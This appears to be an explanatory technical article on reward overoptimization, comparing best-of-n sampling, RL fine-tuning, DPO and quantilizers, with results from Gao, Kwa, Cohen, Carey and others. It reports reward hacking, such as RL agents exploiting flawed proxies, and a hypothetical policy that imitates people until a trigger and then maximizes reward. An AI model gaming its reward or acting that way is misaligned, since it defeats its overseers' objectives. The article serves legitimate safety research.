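At the start of the curve, a second draw can change the success rate only when one answer is correct and the other is wrong. Accuracy therefore rises from n = 1 to n = 2 if a correct answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time, which for normally distributed scores means correct answers have the higher mean. Together, the two conditions give the four shapes. The last column shows how often each combination of mean and spread occurred in the researchers' data, with two of the figures obtained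 by subtraction.

| Shape of the accuracy curve | Higher mean score | Larger spread | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | Correct | Correct | 18.1% |
| Rise, then fall | Correct | Wrong | 70.8% |
| Fall, then rise | Wrong | Correct | 1.4% |
| Steady fall | Wrong | Wrong | 9.7% |

The general theorem rests on extreme value theory, which describes the highest of many independent draws. After suitable rescaling, the maximum can approach only three kinds of distribution: one for light tails such as the normal, one for power-law tails and one for scores with an upper limit. For each, Yano and colleagues compare the typical maximum and its variability between correct and wrong answers. As the number of samples grows, accuracy tends to 1 if the correct answers' maximum becomes reliably higher, to 0 if the wrong answers' maximum does, and to a value in between if neither does. More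 samples therefore help when the correct answers' scores have the heavier tail, so heavy tails are not harmful in themselves.

Even when accuracy tends to 1, it does so slowly, whereas a perfect checker's failure rate would shrink exponentially with n. If scores are normally distributed and the standard deviation for correct answers is s times that for wrong answers, the failure rate falls roughly as 1/n^(s²−1), ignoring slower-changing factors. For s = 1.2, a thousandfold increase in n cuts the failure rate by a factor of only about 20.

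When accuracy rises and then falls, Yano and colleagues estimate the turnover by finding where the two expected maxima meet:

n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²) )

They describe n* as a rough scale rather than the exact best n, but report that it matched the peak well in their simulations with normal scores. It is far from the peak in the example above, where n* is about 3,000 and accuracy peaks between n = 30 and n = 50.

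The formula also shows why the 70.8% figure doesn't imply that accuracy usually falls in practice. For Llama-3-8B's answers to GSM8K problems, the reported means and variances give an n* of about 20 with the Allen Institute's reward model and about 120 with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. When the same Skywork model scores answers from Pythia-12B, a weaker language model, on the harder MATH benchmark, the two variances are 19 and 20, which puts n* far beyond the number of samples anyone could draw. These figures summarize whole benchmarks, and individual problems will differ.

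A larger variance doesn't necessarily mean a heavier upper tail. In both GSM8K cases, the wrong answers' scores are skewed towards low values, so much of their extra spread comes from answers that best-of-n would never select. Yano and colleagues tested how well various distributions fitted the scores of Pythia-12B's MATH answers. With the smallest Skywork model, the wrong answers' scores passed a test for normality in only 23% of cases, while a skewed normal distribution passed in 43%. The normal-score condition therefore probably overstates the risk, which is consistent with the finding that overall accuracy was still rising at n = 8,192.

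## Does the same divergence mean the same amount of optimization under reinforcement learning?

In the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain in reward, so a given number of nats meant less optimization under reinforcement learning. The mismatch can also go the other way, because a trained model can have a tiny divergence from its base distribution and still produce, one time in a hundred, an output that best-of-n would practically never return.

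### Reward at equal divergence

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The cycle then repeats with the adjusted model. Gao and colleagues used a standard algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), with the same kind of proxies and the same gold model as in their best-of-n runs. The gold reward again rose and then fell, but both the rise and the fall took more divergence. They fitted the curve

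R = d·(α − β·log d), where d = √KL

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is β·d. It then declines more gently than the best-of-n curve. At twice the peak's value of d, the best-of-n parabola has lost the entire gain, while the reinforcement learning curve still has 61% of it. The peak's location is sensitive to α/β, with a ratio of 2 putting it at a divergence of 7.4 nats and a ratio of 3 at 55. The same α fitted proxies of every size, while β was smaller for larger proxies.

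The evidence for the reinforcement-learning curve is weaker than for the parabola, which correctly predicted best-of-n results collected after it was chosen. The reinforcement-learning curve also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails at small divergences. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) would fix the slope, but that version extrapolated substantially worse.

Gao and colleagues attribute the larger divergence under reinforcement learning to its step-by-step training. Each step starts from the model the previous step produced, and without a penalty on divergence, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Best-of-n instead searches close to the base distribution, and its divergence grows with log n.

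Training can also change features of the answers that have nothing to do with the score. The divergence from the base distribution is the sum of two parts:

KL = divergence between the two distributions of scores + average divergence among answers with the same score

Under best-of-n, the last part is zero because answers with equal scores keep their base proportions, but training can change those proportions. Suppose the top 1% of the base distribution consists of a million equally likely answers, all with the same score. A model that gives only these answers, all equally often, has a divergence of 4.6 nats. A model that learns to give just one of them has a divergence of 18.4 nats and the same reward.

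In theory, training could match best-of-n, because the tilted distribution that training with a KL penalty aims for gives at least as much proxy reward as best-of-n for the same divergence. Khalaf and colleagues compared the tilted distribution with a variant of best-of-n at equal expected reward and found almost the same divergence for both. The large gap in the PPO experiments therefore comes from how the algorithm changes the model, not from a limit on what a trained model could achieve. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites earlier work that similarly found best-of-n often had a better trade-off between win rate and KL than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

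OpenAI's post on Goodhart's law reports that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach a divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and that best-of-n would need an n of around 60,000 to reach the same divergence. This comparison equates the two methods only in divergence. If best-of-n gains more reward per nat, it would need fewer than 60,000 samples to match the trained model's proxy reward. The post notes that "not all nats are equal" and describes best-of-n as more efficient per nat at small divergences but less efficient in computation at large ones.

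### Reward at equal proxy score

The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead of the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning did at first need a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward then peaked higher. The researchers concluded that KL divergence is useful for comparing runs of one method but should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods. They suggested using the proxy reward instead, since both methods optimize it directly.

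They also tested the usual safeguard, a KL penalty during training. With a 1.2-billion-parameter model and a proxy of the same size, the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, as the theory of the tilted distribution suggests, but did not measurably raise the gold reward. It only made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as early stopping would. Because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, they left it out of all their other reinforcement-learning runs.

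They caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm, most of which they left at their defaults. PPO itself also limits how far each update moves the model from a recent version of itself. This limit slows the growth of the divergence from the base too, and it seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, though the researchers did not know why.

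A more recent experiment supports part of this finding. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) varied the KL penalty while training a one-billion-parameter model to summarize. Stronger penalties kept the divergence lower but reduced exploration. An alternative method, which suppresses updates where the reward model seems unreliable, reached the highest peak gold reward at a moderate divergence. The paper argues that a KL penalty controls how far a model moves but not in which direction. Because the same paper proposes the alternative method, an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

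Another remedy is to collect fresh human comparisons during training and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their fitted curve. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the final gold reward rises by

β·d·log k

They did not test this prediction, and it must fail for large k, because the fitted curve breaks down at small distances.

The two methods can also work best with different reward models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model which ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can do worse in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one. Unlike best-of-n, reinforcement learning depends on the size of the score differences between the answers the model currently writes, so the model may learn slowly from a reward model that ranks those answers perfectly but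 gives them nearly equal scores.

### How a small divergence can hide a large change

Suppose a model's base distribution gives some harmful output a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Training then moves 1% of the probability onto that output and leaves the rest in its original proportions. The divergence is

0.01 · log(0.01/10⁻²⁰) + 0.99 · log 0.99 = 0.414 − 0.010 ≈ 0.40 nats

If scores never tie, best-of-3 has a divergence of 0.43 nats, slightly more than the trained model's. It can at most triple the output's probability, from 10⁻²⁰ to 3 × 10⁻²⁰. The trained model makes the same output 10¹⁸ times as likely, so one user in a hundred will see it.

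This change adds little to the KL because the logarithm of the density ratio is multiplied by the output's new probability, which is only 1%. If the output were another 10²⁰ times rarer under the base distribution, the KL would rise by only 0.46 nats. Best-of-n would need about 10¹⁸ samples to return the output at its original rarity 1% of the time, even if it had the highest score, and the formula would then give a KL of about 40 nats.

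Best-of-n is therefore restrained because it caps the density ratio at n, not because its KL divergence is small. Restraining a trained model in the same way requires a measure that is sensitive to large ratios. The chi-squared divergence, which squares the ratio, is about 10¹⁶ for the trained model and 0.8 for best-of-3. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) replaces KL with this divergence in a method that trains on a fixed set of preference comparisons, and proves that the method is robust to overoptimization.

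The choice of base distribution also matters. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers a base model that has learned to imitate trusted people. The imitator may give a small probability to an action those people would never take, because it can't rule the action out. A model identical to the imitator then has infinite divergence from the people, even though its divergence from the imitator is zero. Best-of-n has the same weakness. If the imitator gives the action a probability of one in a thousand and the scorer ranks it highest, best-of-100 takes it almost 10% of the time.

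They prove a stronger result for an idealized imitator that averages over all computable predictors and favours simple ones. Consider a policy that imitates people until some easily described event first happens, then maximizes its reward from then on. Because the policy has a short description, the imitator must give it some weight w, so the policy's divergence from the imitator is at most log(1/w), however long it acts. If the extra description takes 20 bits, the divergence is at most 13.9 nats over the policy's whole lifetime. More training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before run out extremely slowly.

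No real system is such an imitator. Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model by reinforcement learning, using the predictive model Mixtral-8x7B as its base, and found that it exploited the fact that the base model does not readily rule out simple behaviour. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and think present systems are too weak to show the full failure.

### Heavy-tailed errors under a KL penalty

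The 1% example is worst when a few outputs have enormous proxy rewards. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers heavy-tailed proxy rewards, where the share of answers above a given score shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the score rises. It proves that for any target and any divergence above zero, some distribution within that divergence of the base distribution has an average proxy reward above the target.

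Their construction raises the probability of scores above a high threshold t to about c/t. For example, under a power law in which the share of answers scoring above x is 1/x³, raising the share above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% increases the average proxy reward by about 15 points, at a divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the share above 100,000 from 10⁻¹⁵ to 0.01% achieves the same gain at a divergence of 0.0024 nats. Higher thresholds reduce the divergence further.

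The true reward hardly changes, because almost every answer is still ordinary. If true rewards are normally distributed, the square-root bound limits the change in their average to 0.07 standard deviations at a divergence of 0.0024 nats. As the divergence shrinks towards zero, the proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the true reward approaches the base average. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart".

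The theorem shows that such distributions exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on the dynamics of training, and that the reward and the divergence would more likely both grow, which may let the true reward grow too. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed value. Once the average reward is large, making the rare hacks more extreme raises it further without increasing the divergence, so training puts little pressure on the model to preserve the quality of ordinary answers.

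Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true reward, the optimal distribution's true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens. This happens because the tilt factor exp((X + V)/β), where V is the true reward and X the error, splits into one factor for each, so the true reward is tilted exactly as it would be without any error. The result requires the error's tail to be thinner than exponential, because with an exponential tail no optimal distribution exists once the penalty is weak enough.

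Whether the error is independent of quality matters here, as it does for best-of-n. In one counterexample, the error averages zero at every level of quality but affects only middling answers, so strong selection returns almost entirely middling answers.

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but its scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, a more realistic base distribution, also looked approximately normal.

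Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, the researchers also searched for token strings that Starling scored highly, using a method developed for attacks on language models. The best string scored only about 2.6 points above the average of the Llama texts, and its log-probability under the Llama model was −1,340. A model that produced this string 1% of the time would diverge from the Llama model by 13.35 nats and raise average reward by 0.026 points. Keeping the highest-scoring of 630,000 ordinary answers gives the same divergence and, in the researchers' assessment, would raise average reward far more.

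These tests suggest that catastrophic Goodhart was not a danger with those two models. But they measured the tail of the proxy reward rather than the tail of its error, and a search can miss rare high-scoring strings among more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. Gao and colleagues did see gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think this most likely happened because the errors in that experiment depended on quality, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails.

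### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

By 2024 many developers had replaced reinforcement learning with direct alignment algorithms, which train a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), inverts the formula for the tilted distribution. If the trained model were the optimum for some reward, that reward would be β·log(new/base) plus a constant for each prompt. Training adjusts the model so that this implied reward is higher for the answer people preferred than for the one they rejected.

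Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, on Reddit summaries in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven penalty strengths and used GPT-4 to judge how often each model's summaries beat a reference. The win rate rose and then fell as the divergence increased. With weak penalties, it often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

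Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fitted these win rates well, with about half the error of a curve quadratic in KL. A curve quadratic in d, the form used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The two fits are too close to favour either form, and a good fit to either one doesn't show which kind of optimization produced the win rates. GPT-4's judgement is also a proxy for human preference.

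These methods don't use a reward model to score new answers during training, so the decline can't come from errors in such scores. Rafailov and colleagues attribute it to training comparisons that don't sufficiently constrain the model's behaviour outside them. Adjusting for length, a known weakness of these methods, did not remove the decline. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) later compared the performance of several versions of DPO at each divergence, and reported better peak performance with its own method of adjusting the penalty.

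### Is best-of-n safer at equal performance?

In December 2022, forum commenters debated this question under Buck (2022), *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, a post about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One commenter, davidad, argued that filtering a model's outputs is safer than training the model on the same feedback. In human writing, text that looks well reasoned tends to be internally coherent, and a model that imitates this writing inherits the correlation. Selecting among the model's outputs preserves the correlation, but training can break it by teaching the model to produce text that only looks well reasoned.

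Erik Jenner gave a simple version of the argument with two correlated normal variables, one for the proxy and one for the true reward. With a correlation of 0.5, picking the best of 1,000 samples by proxy raises the proxy by 3.24 standard deviations and the true reward by 1.62. Training might instead shift the proxy's mean by 3.24 standard deviations and leave the true reward unchanged. Jenner claimed only that changing a model's parameters can break a correlation in a way that selection doesn't, not that real training does this.

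Buck replied that the optimum of training with a KL penalty is the tilted distribution, and that he saw no general reason for this to be worse than best-of-n. Jenner's example supports him. Shifting the proxy alone gives a divergence of 7.0 nats, while tilting the distribution gives only 5.3 nats and also raises the true reward by 1.62. A KL penalty therefore favours tilting, which keeps the correlation, provided that training can find the tilted distribution and the model can represent it.

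Much of the disagreement concerned that proviso. Sam Marks described a model that divides a fixed amount of influence among three components. The first produces answers that are both true and persuasive, the second answers that are only true, and the third answers that are only persuasive. Training for persuasiveness gives all the influence to the component whose answers are most persuasive on average. If that is the third, truthfulness drops to zero, whereas filtering would have raised it. Paul Christiano answered that the result depends on the model's inability to represent the filtered distribution. Marks doubted that his example explained the failures seen in practice, since best-of-n also overoptimizes in practice but not in the example.

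Another commenter, LawrenceC, gave an example where the density-ratio cap matters. A million ordinary sentences have rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence has a reward of 100,000. Keeping only sentences with a reward above 99 returns the adversarial one about once in 10,000 draws. A tilted distribution needs β above about 7,200 to return it less than half the time. At that setting, the tilt barely favors better ordinary sentences, making the best just 1.4% more likely than the worst.

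On the other side, Buck pointed to Gao and colleagues' finding that gold reward was similar at equal proxy reward, but LawrenceC noted that the trained models had much larger divergences at that point. Extra divergence is a sign of a broken correlation in Jenner's example, but it can also come from harmless changes in wording. The higher peak in gold reward suggests that the extra divergence did no overall harm in Gao and colleagues' experiment. This doesn't fully answer davidad's worry about the difference between what raters approve and what they would conclude after long deliberation, because the gold model represents only what raters approve.

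Best-of-n might also look safer only because nobody applies it as strongly as reinforcement learning. Jenner suggested that strong enough filtering can destroy correlations too, and LawrenceC said that taking the best of 10¹³ samples, which is roughly 30 nats, would not clearly be safe either.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) compares reinforcement learning to filtering on tasks where a program accepts or rejects each answer and some accepted answers are cheats. The filter keeps accepted answers in the same relative proportions as the base model produces them. In one series of runs that trained a single model on many prompts at once, the share of cheats ranged from 10 percentage points below the filter's to 66 points above it. A strong KL penalty brought the trained model's share back to the filter's. In a setting where training had been reducing cheating, the penalty removed that benefit and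 cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

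## How does best-of-n compare with a quantilizer?

A quantilizer picks an answer at random from the top-scoring slice of the base distribution, while best-of-n returns the highest-scoring of n draws. Both rules cap how much more likely any answer can become than under the base distribution, which limits the expected harm from flaws that the proxy reward misses. A quantilizer reaches a higher average score rank than best-of-n under the same cap, but a lower one at the same KL divergence.

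### Random choice from the top slice

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper, *Quantilizers*. She was concerned that a system maximizing an incomplete goal may reach it in ways nobody intended. For example, a program built to make money on the stock market might cause a crash if its designers didn't include avoiding crashes in its goal.

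A q-quantilizer ranks the base distribution by proxy reward, discards everything below the top fraction q, and samples from the rest in base proportions. The new probability of an answer y is

base(y)/q in the top fraction q, and 0 below it

At q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximizer that can choose only among answers the base distribution can produce.

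An answer that straddles the boundary gets whatever probability is left over. In the earlier model with three answers, whose base probabilities from worst to best are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, a quantilizer with q = 1/4 returns the best answer with probability 0.1/0.25, or 40%, and the middle one the other 60% of the time. Best-of-four returns the best answer 34.4% of the time and occasionally returns the worst.

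If scores never tie, a q-quantilizer has the same output distribution as threshold rejection sampling that accepts only the top fraction q of the base distribution by score. Its divergence from the base distribution is therefore log(1/q).

### The bound on hidden cost

Let c(y) be the harm an answer does that the proxy reward doesn't register. It can be zero but not negative, and nobody needs to know what it is. A quantilizer makes no answer more than 1/q times as likely as before, so

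average cost after selection ≤ Σ (base(y)/q) · c(y) = (1/q) · average cost under the base distribution

MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, gives two examples. On average, choosing from the top 10% causes at most ten times as much harm as sampling from the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1% at most a hundred times as much. The harm reaches these limits when all the harmful answers are in the top 10% or 1%.

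Best-of-n satisfies the same bound with n in place of 1/q. The winner is one of the n draws, so its cost can't exceed the total cost of all n, which on average is n times the expected cost of one draw. This argument doesn't depend on the scores, so it holds for any scorer and any way of breaking ties, and even for an adversary who looks through the n draws and picks the most harmful one.

Taylor also proved that a q-quantilizer achieves the highest expected proxy reward possible when expected cost must be at most 1/q times the base cost for every non-negative cost function. One such function puts all the cost on a single answer, so no answer can be more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. The highest average proxy reward under that cap comes from raising the best answer to its limit, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one, which produces the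 q-quantilizer. Best-of-n meets the requirement for q = 1/n, but it leaves most of the top answers below their limit and puts the remaining probability on worse ones.

The bound also gives a way to choose q. Suppose proxy rewards are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model never underrates an answer but overrates base samples by 0.01 on average. A quantilizer's average true reward is then at least its average proxy reward minus 0.01/q. This guarantee is highest at q = 2.6%, where it is 1.94. The highest guarantee for best-of-n is 1.76, at about n = 40. Much stronger selection makes the guarantee worse. At q = 0.1%, the average proxy reward is 3.37, but the average true reward could be as much as 10 lower.

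### What else the operator might know

The optimality theorem assumes that all the operator knows about the cost is that it is never negative and that its average under the base distribution is bounded. If the operator knows more, other rules can do better than a quantilizer.

Suppose the operator knows that every harmful answer lies in the top 0.1% by score. A rule that skips this slice and samples from the next 1/64 of the base distribution never returns a harmful answer, and its average score rank is 0.991, only 0.001 lower than that of a quantilizer with q = 1/64. But if harmful answers begin a little further down, skipping the top slice removes the good answers above them and makes the harmful ones more likely.

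If the operator instead knows the root-mean-square size of the reward model's errors, the Cauchy–Schwarz bound limits the average error after selection to 5.7 times that size for best-of-64 and 8 times for a quantilizer with q = 1/64. The factor is also 5.7 for a quantilizer with the same average score rank as best-of-64, so the quantilizer loses its advantage under this measure of error.

### The two densities at n = 64

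The quantilizer's density over score rank u is constant at 1/q for ranks above 1 − q and zero below. The best-of-n density, n·uⁿ⁻¹, rises smoothly and reaches n only at u = 1. For n = 64, this density passes 1 at rank 0.936, so selection makes the top 6.4% of answers more likely and the rest less likely. Within the top 1/64 of answers, the density rises from about 24 to 64.

The table compares best-of-64 with three quantilizers. The first has the same cost factor as best-of-64, the second the same average rank, and the third the same divergence. The gain is in standard deviations and is calculated assuming normal scores.

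| Rule | Cost factor | KL (nats) | Average rank | Gain in proxy reward | Chance of a top-1% answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | 64 | 3.17 | 0.985 | 2.34 | 47% |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/64 | 64 | 4.16 | 0.992 | 2.51 | 64% |
| Quantilizer, q = 3.1% | 32.5 | 3.48 | 0.985 | 2.26 | 33% |
| Quantilizer, q = 4.2% | 24 | 3.17 | 0.979 | 2.14 | 24% |

With the same cost factor, the quantilizer scores higher on average than best-of-64 because it samples only from the top 1/64 of the base distribution. In best-of-64, 36.5% of winners fall outside that range. For large n, the share of winners outside the top 1/n approaches 1/e, or about 37%.

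A quantilizer with the same average rank as best-of-n has about half the cost factor. Its average rank is 1 − q/2, which equals best-of-n's average rank of n/(n+1) when q = 2/(n+1). The quantilizer's cost factor, 1/q, is then (n+1)/2, compared with n for best-of-n.

At the same divergence of 3.17 nats, best-of-64 has a higher average rank than the quantilizer. For normal scores, it also has a higher average reward, achieving 93% of the tilted distribution's gain compared with the quantilizer's 85%. The divergence depends on the logarithm of the density ratio, so high ratios increase it only mildly. Best-of-64 can therefore make the very best answers up to 64 times as likely, while a quantilizer with the same divergence can make them at most 24 times as likely.

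A quantilizer can do better than best-of-n at equal divergence if the operator needs only an acceptable answer. If any answer in the top 4.2% is acceptable, the matched quantilizer always supplies one, while best-of-64 does so 93.5% of the time.

Best-of-64 and a quantilizer with q = 1/64 have the same cost factor but can carry different risks. If the harmful answers are the top 1% by score, best-of-64 returns a harmful answer less often than the quantilizer does. The same is true of any slice at the very top, because the chance that at least one of 64 draws falls in a slice is always less than 64 times the slice's probability. The bound of 64 is therefore pessimistic for best-of-64 unless the harm is concentrated in answers so rare that two of them almost never appear in the same batch.

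### Building a quantilizer from samples

An operator can build a quantilizer by estimating the score that marks the top fraction q of answers and using it as the threshold in rejection sampling. For q = 1/64, this takes 64 draws on average, as many as best-of-64 always takes, but about 5% of the time it takes more than 192. Each prompt needs its own threshold. If the operator estimates it from 1,000 answers, only about 16 of them lie above it, so the true q typically differs from 1/64 by about a quarter, and 1/q could easily be 50 or 85 instead of 64.

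In another method, which needs no threshold, the operator draws N answers and picks one at random from the k with the highest scores, where k/N = q. An answer with base probability b appears N·b times on average, and each appearance has at most a 1/k chance of selection, so its new probability is at most N·b/k, or b/q. The cost guarantee therefore holds exactly for a pool of any size, and a larger pool only improves the reward. For q = 1/64, the average rank is 0.988 when choosing from the top two of 128 and 0.991 from the top ten of 640, and it approaches 0.992 as the pool grows.

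With a pool of 64 and k = 1, this procedure is best-of-64. Best-of-n is therefore the approximation of a quantilizer with q = 1/n that needs the fewest samples. It gets somewhat less proxy reward than the exact quantilizer but keeps the same guarantee.

LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a topic page on a forum where researchers discuss AI safety, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That seems too pessimistic for moderate values of q, since developers already routinely draw 64 samples. At q = one in a billion, however, sampling is infeasible, and the operator would have to search or train a model instead. A writer for the Forethought newsletter, replying to a reader, said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. A trained model only approximates the target distribution, and the quantilizer's guarantee fails if the model gives some harmful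 answer with more than 1/q times that answer's base probability.

### When the score can also be too low

Taylor's guarantee assumes that the proxy reward may overrate answers but never underrates them. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, drops that assumption. He writes the true reward as the proxy reward plus a hidden reward, which can be positive or negative, and assumes that the hidden reward averages at least −k over human demonstrations. The designers may therefore leave a requirement out of the proxy reward, as long as the demonstrators mostly respect it.

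If the hidden reward never exceeds some limit c, a quantilizer's average true reward is at least

average proxy reward after selection − k/q − c·(1−q)/q

The last term arises because hidden benefits in ordinary answers can offset hidden harms in the base average. The harms can then exceed k, and selection may keep them while discarding the benefits. At q = 1/64, every unit of c lowers the guarantee by 63. By the same proof, best-of-64 has the same two penalties, 64·k and 63·c. Carey shows that a quantilizer with a suitable q still has the best guarantee in this case.

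That changes if the hidden reward can't fall below −c but has no upper limit. Maximizing the proxy guarantees its highest value minus c, and imitating the demonstrations guarantees their average proxy reward minus k. No other strategy can guarantee more than the higher of these two, so there is no reason to quantilize. Carey's theorem says that every strategy's guarantee is at most the lower of the two, but this contradicts the guarantee he proves for maximizing, and his proof supports only the higher limit.

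If the hidden reward has no limit in either direction, exact imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee. Suppose the hidden reward is −1,000 for the top-scoring half of answers and +1,000 for the bottom half. It averages zero under the base distribution, so the demonstrations look harmless. Every quantilizer with q of 1/2 or less gets −1,000, and even best-of-2 averages −500, because it picks an answer from the top half three-quarters of the time.

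Methods that maximize a weighted sum of proxy reward and closeness to the demonstrations can do worse than a quantilizer even when hidden rewards are never positive. Such a method may return the same answer every time. If that answer is extremely rare in the base distribution, it may be very harmful without noticeably affecting the base average, so the possible loss has no limit.

### Carey's three tasks

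Carey also tested quantilizers on three control tasks in which he deliberately gave the system a flawed proxy for the true reward. In Mountain Car, a car in a valley should quickly reach the finish on the right-hand hill, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot should stay upright and move forwards, but the proxy rewarded leaning forwards. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score, and the true reward subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it scores points indefinitely.

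To build each quantilizer, he ranked recorded human games by proxy reward and trained a network to imitate only the top fraction q, which ranged from 50% down to 1%. He compared these networks with one that imitated all the games and with a reinforcement learning system that maximized the proxy. There were 901 recorded games for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball.

The reinforcement learning systems exploited the flaw in all three tasks. The car stayed on the hill without finishing, the robot leaned forwards and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers got a higher true reward than these systems in each task, but only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 1% did substantially better than plain imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the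 baselines on these tasks is therefore too strong.

The results also don't match the theory. Video Pinball is the only task whose hidden reward has an upper limit, so the guarantee applies there, but quantilization worked best in Hopper. In the human Hopper games, leaning forwards correlated with good performance, so selecting for it also selected better games.

These experiments provide little evidence about the guarantee itself, because Carey trained networks on small samples of games instead of sampling from a known distribution. The top 1% contains about 38 games in Hopper and four in Video Pinball. A network trained on so few games may play worse because it has less data to learn from. Best-of-n, by contrast, leaves the trained base model unchanged and selects among its outputs.

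More recently, Khattar and colleagues tried a related remedy on simulated robots. They chose randomly among 75 candidates, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen, and found a modest benefit.

### Can the base distribution be trusted?

Both guarantees are relative to the base distribution, so they offer little protection if harmful answers are common in it. A model that imitates human text may sometimes write as a malicious or reckless author, and selecting for impressive answers could favour such authors.

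This dependence limits how useful strong selection can be. Suppose a base sample solves a hard problem one time in a million and does serious harm one time in a billion. To solve the problem half the time, a selection rule must make solutions 500,000 times as likely. A cap that permits this also permits a 0.05% chance of harm, which the operator might accept. If harm were as common as success in the base distribution, the bound would allow a 50% chance of harm. Whether strong selection is worth the risk therefore depends on how much rarer harm is than success in the base distribution, and no choice of q or n changes that ratio.

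Defenders of quantilizers reply that the method was meant to be safer than maximizing when the base distribution is acceptable and modest selection is enough, not to make the base distribution itself safer. MIRI gives the example of a system asked to reduce cancer rates, which could do so by making people die of another disease first. If the base distribution would very rarely produce this plan, a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it, however well it scores.

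The same reasoning applies to delegation. A system that only has to reach a fixed target could do so by building a maximizer to work on its behalf. According to MIRI, a quantilizer can avoid this if building a maximizer is very unlikely under the base distribution. Inventing thousands of trivial variations on a dangerous plan wouldn't get around the cap either, because the cap applies to their combined base probability, which doesn't increase when more of them are listed.

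A harder problem arises when ordinary actions have large unseen consequences, some very good and some very bad. These may cancel out in the base distribution's average, but a cost that counts only the bad ones is enormous, and multiplying it by 1/q gives a useless bound. MIRI lists this among the method's limitations, and Carey finds that only imitation has a guarantee in this case.

### Repeated decisions

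The cap applies to one decision, and caps multiply when a system makes several. Suppose a system chooses two numbers between 0 and 1, the base distribution is uniform, and the score is their sum. A quantilizer with q = 1/8 that treats the pair as one decision samples from all pairs whose sum is at least 1.5. If it quantilizes each number separately, both numbers always lie between 0.875 and 1. Only one base pair in 64 falls in that region, so if the region contains all the harm, quantilizing separately multiplies the expected harm by 64, compared with 8 for the joint decision. Applying best-of-8 to each number separately can also multiply the expected harm by at most 64.

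One reply is to assume that harm adds up across decisions and that no harm depends on a combination of them. The expected total harm is then at most 8 times its base value, however many decisions there are. Under a similar assumption, quantilization extends to planning problems in which each action affects the next situation, and finding the best plan is about as feasible for a computer as in ordinary optimization.

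That assumption can fail badly. A trading program might buy or sell one share every minute while another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and eventually runs the record as a program. No single trade is more than twice as likely as under random trading, and none is harmful by itself, but a particular sequence of a million trades could still spell out a dangerous program. Quantilizing each trade separately does not tend to produce that sequence, but a system that produced it deliberately would also satisfy a bound based on additive costs.

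### Is it only a maximizer with a short output?

Some critics argue that a q-quantilizer is in effect a maximizer whose output is limited to log₂(1/q) bits, which is 6 bits for q = 1/64. In best-of-64, for example, the scorer is given 64 random answers and contributes only the position of the best one, which takes 6 bits to write down. Conversely, if the base distribution gives each b-bit strategy a probability of roughly 2⁻ᵇ, a quantilizer with q slightly below 2⁻ᵇ does at least as well as the best b-bit strategy. Safety researchers had already considered restricting a powerful system's output and found it unsatisfactory, so on this view quantilizers fail too.

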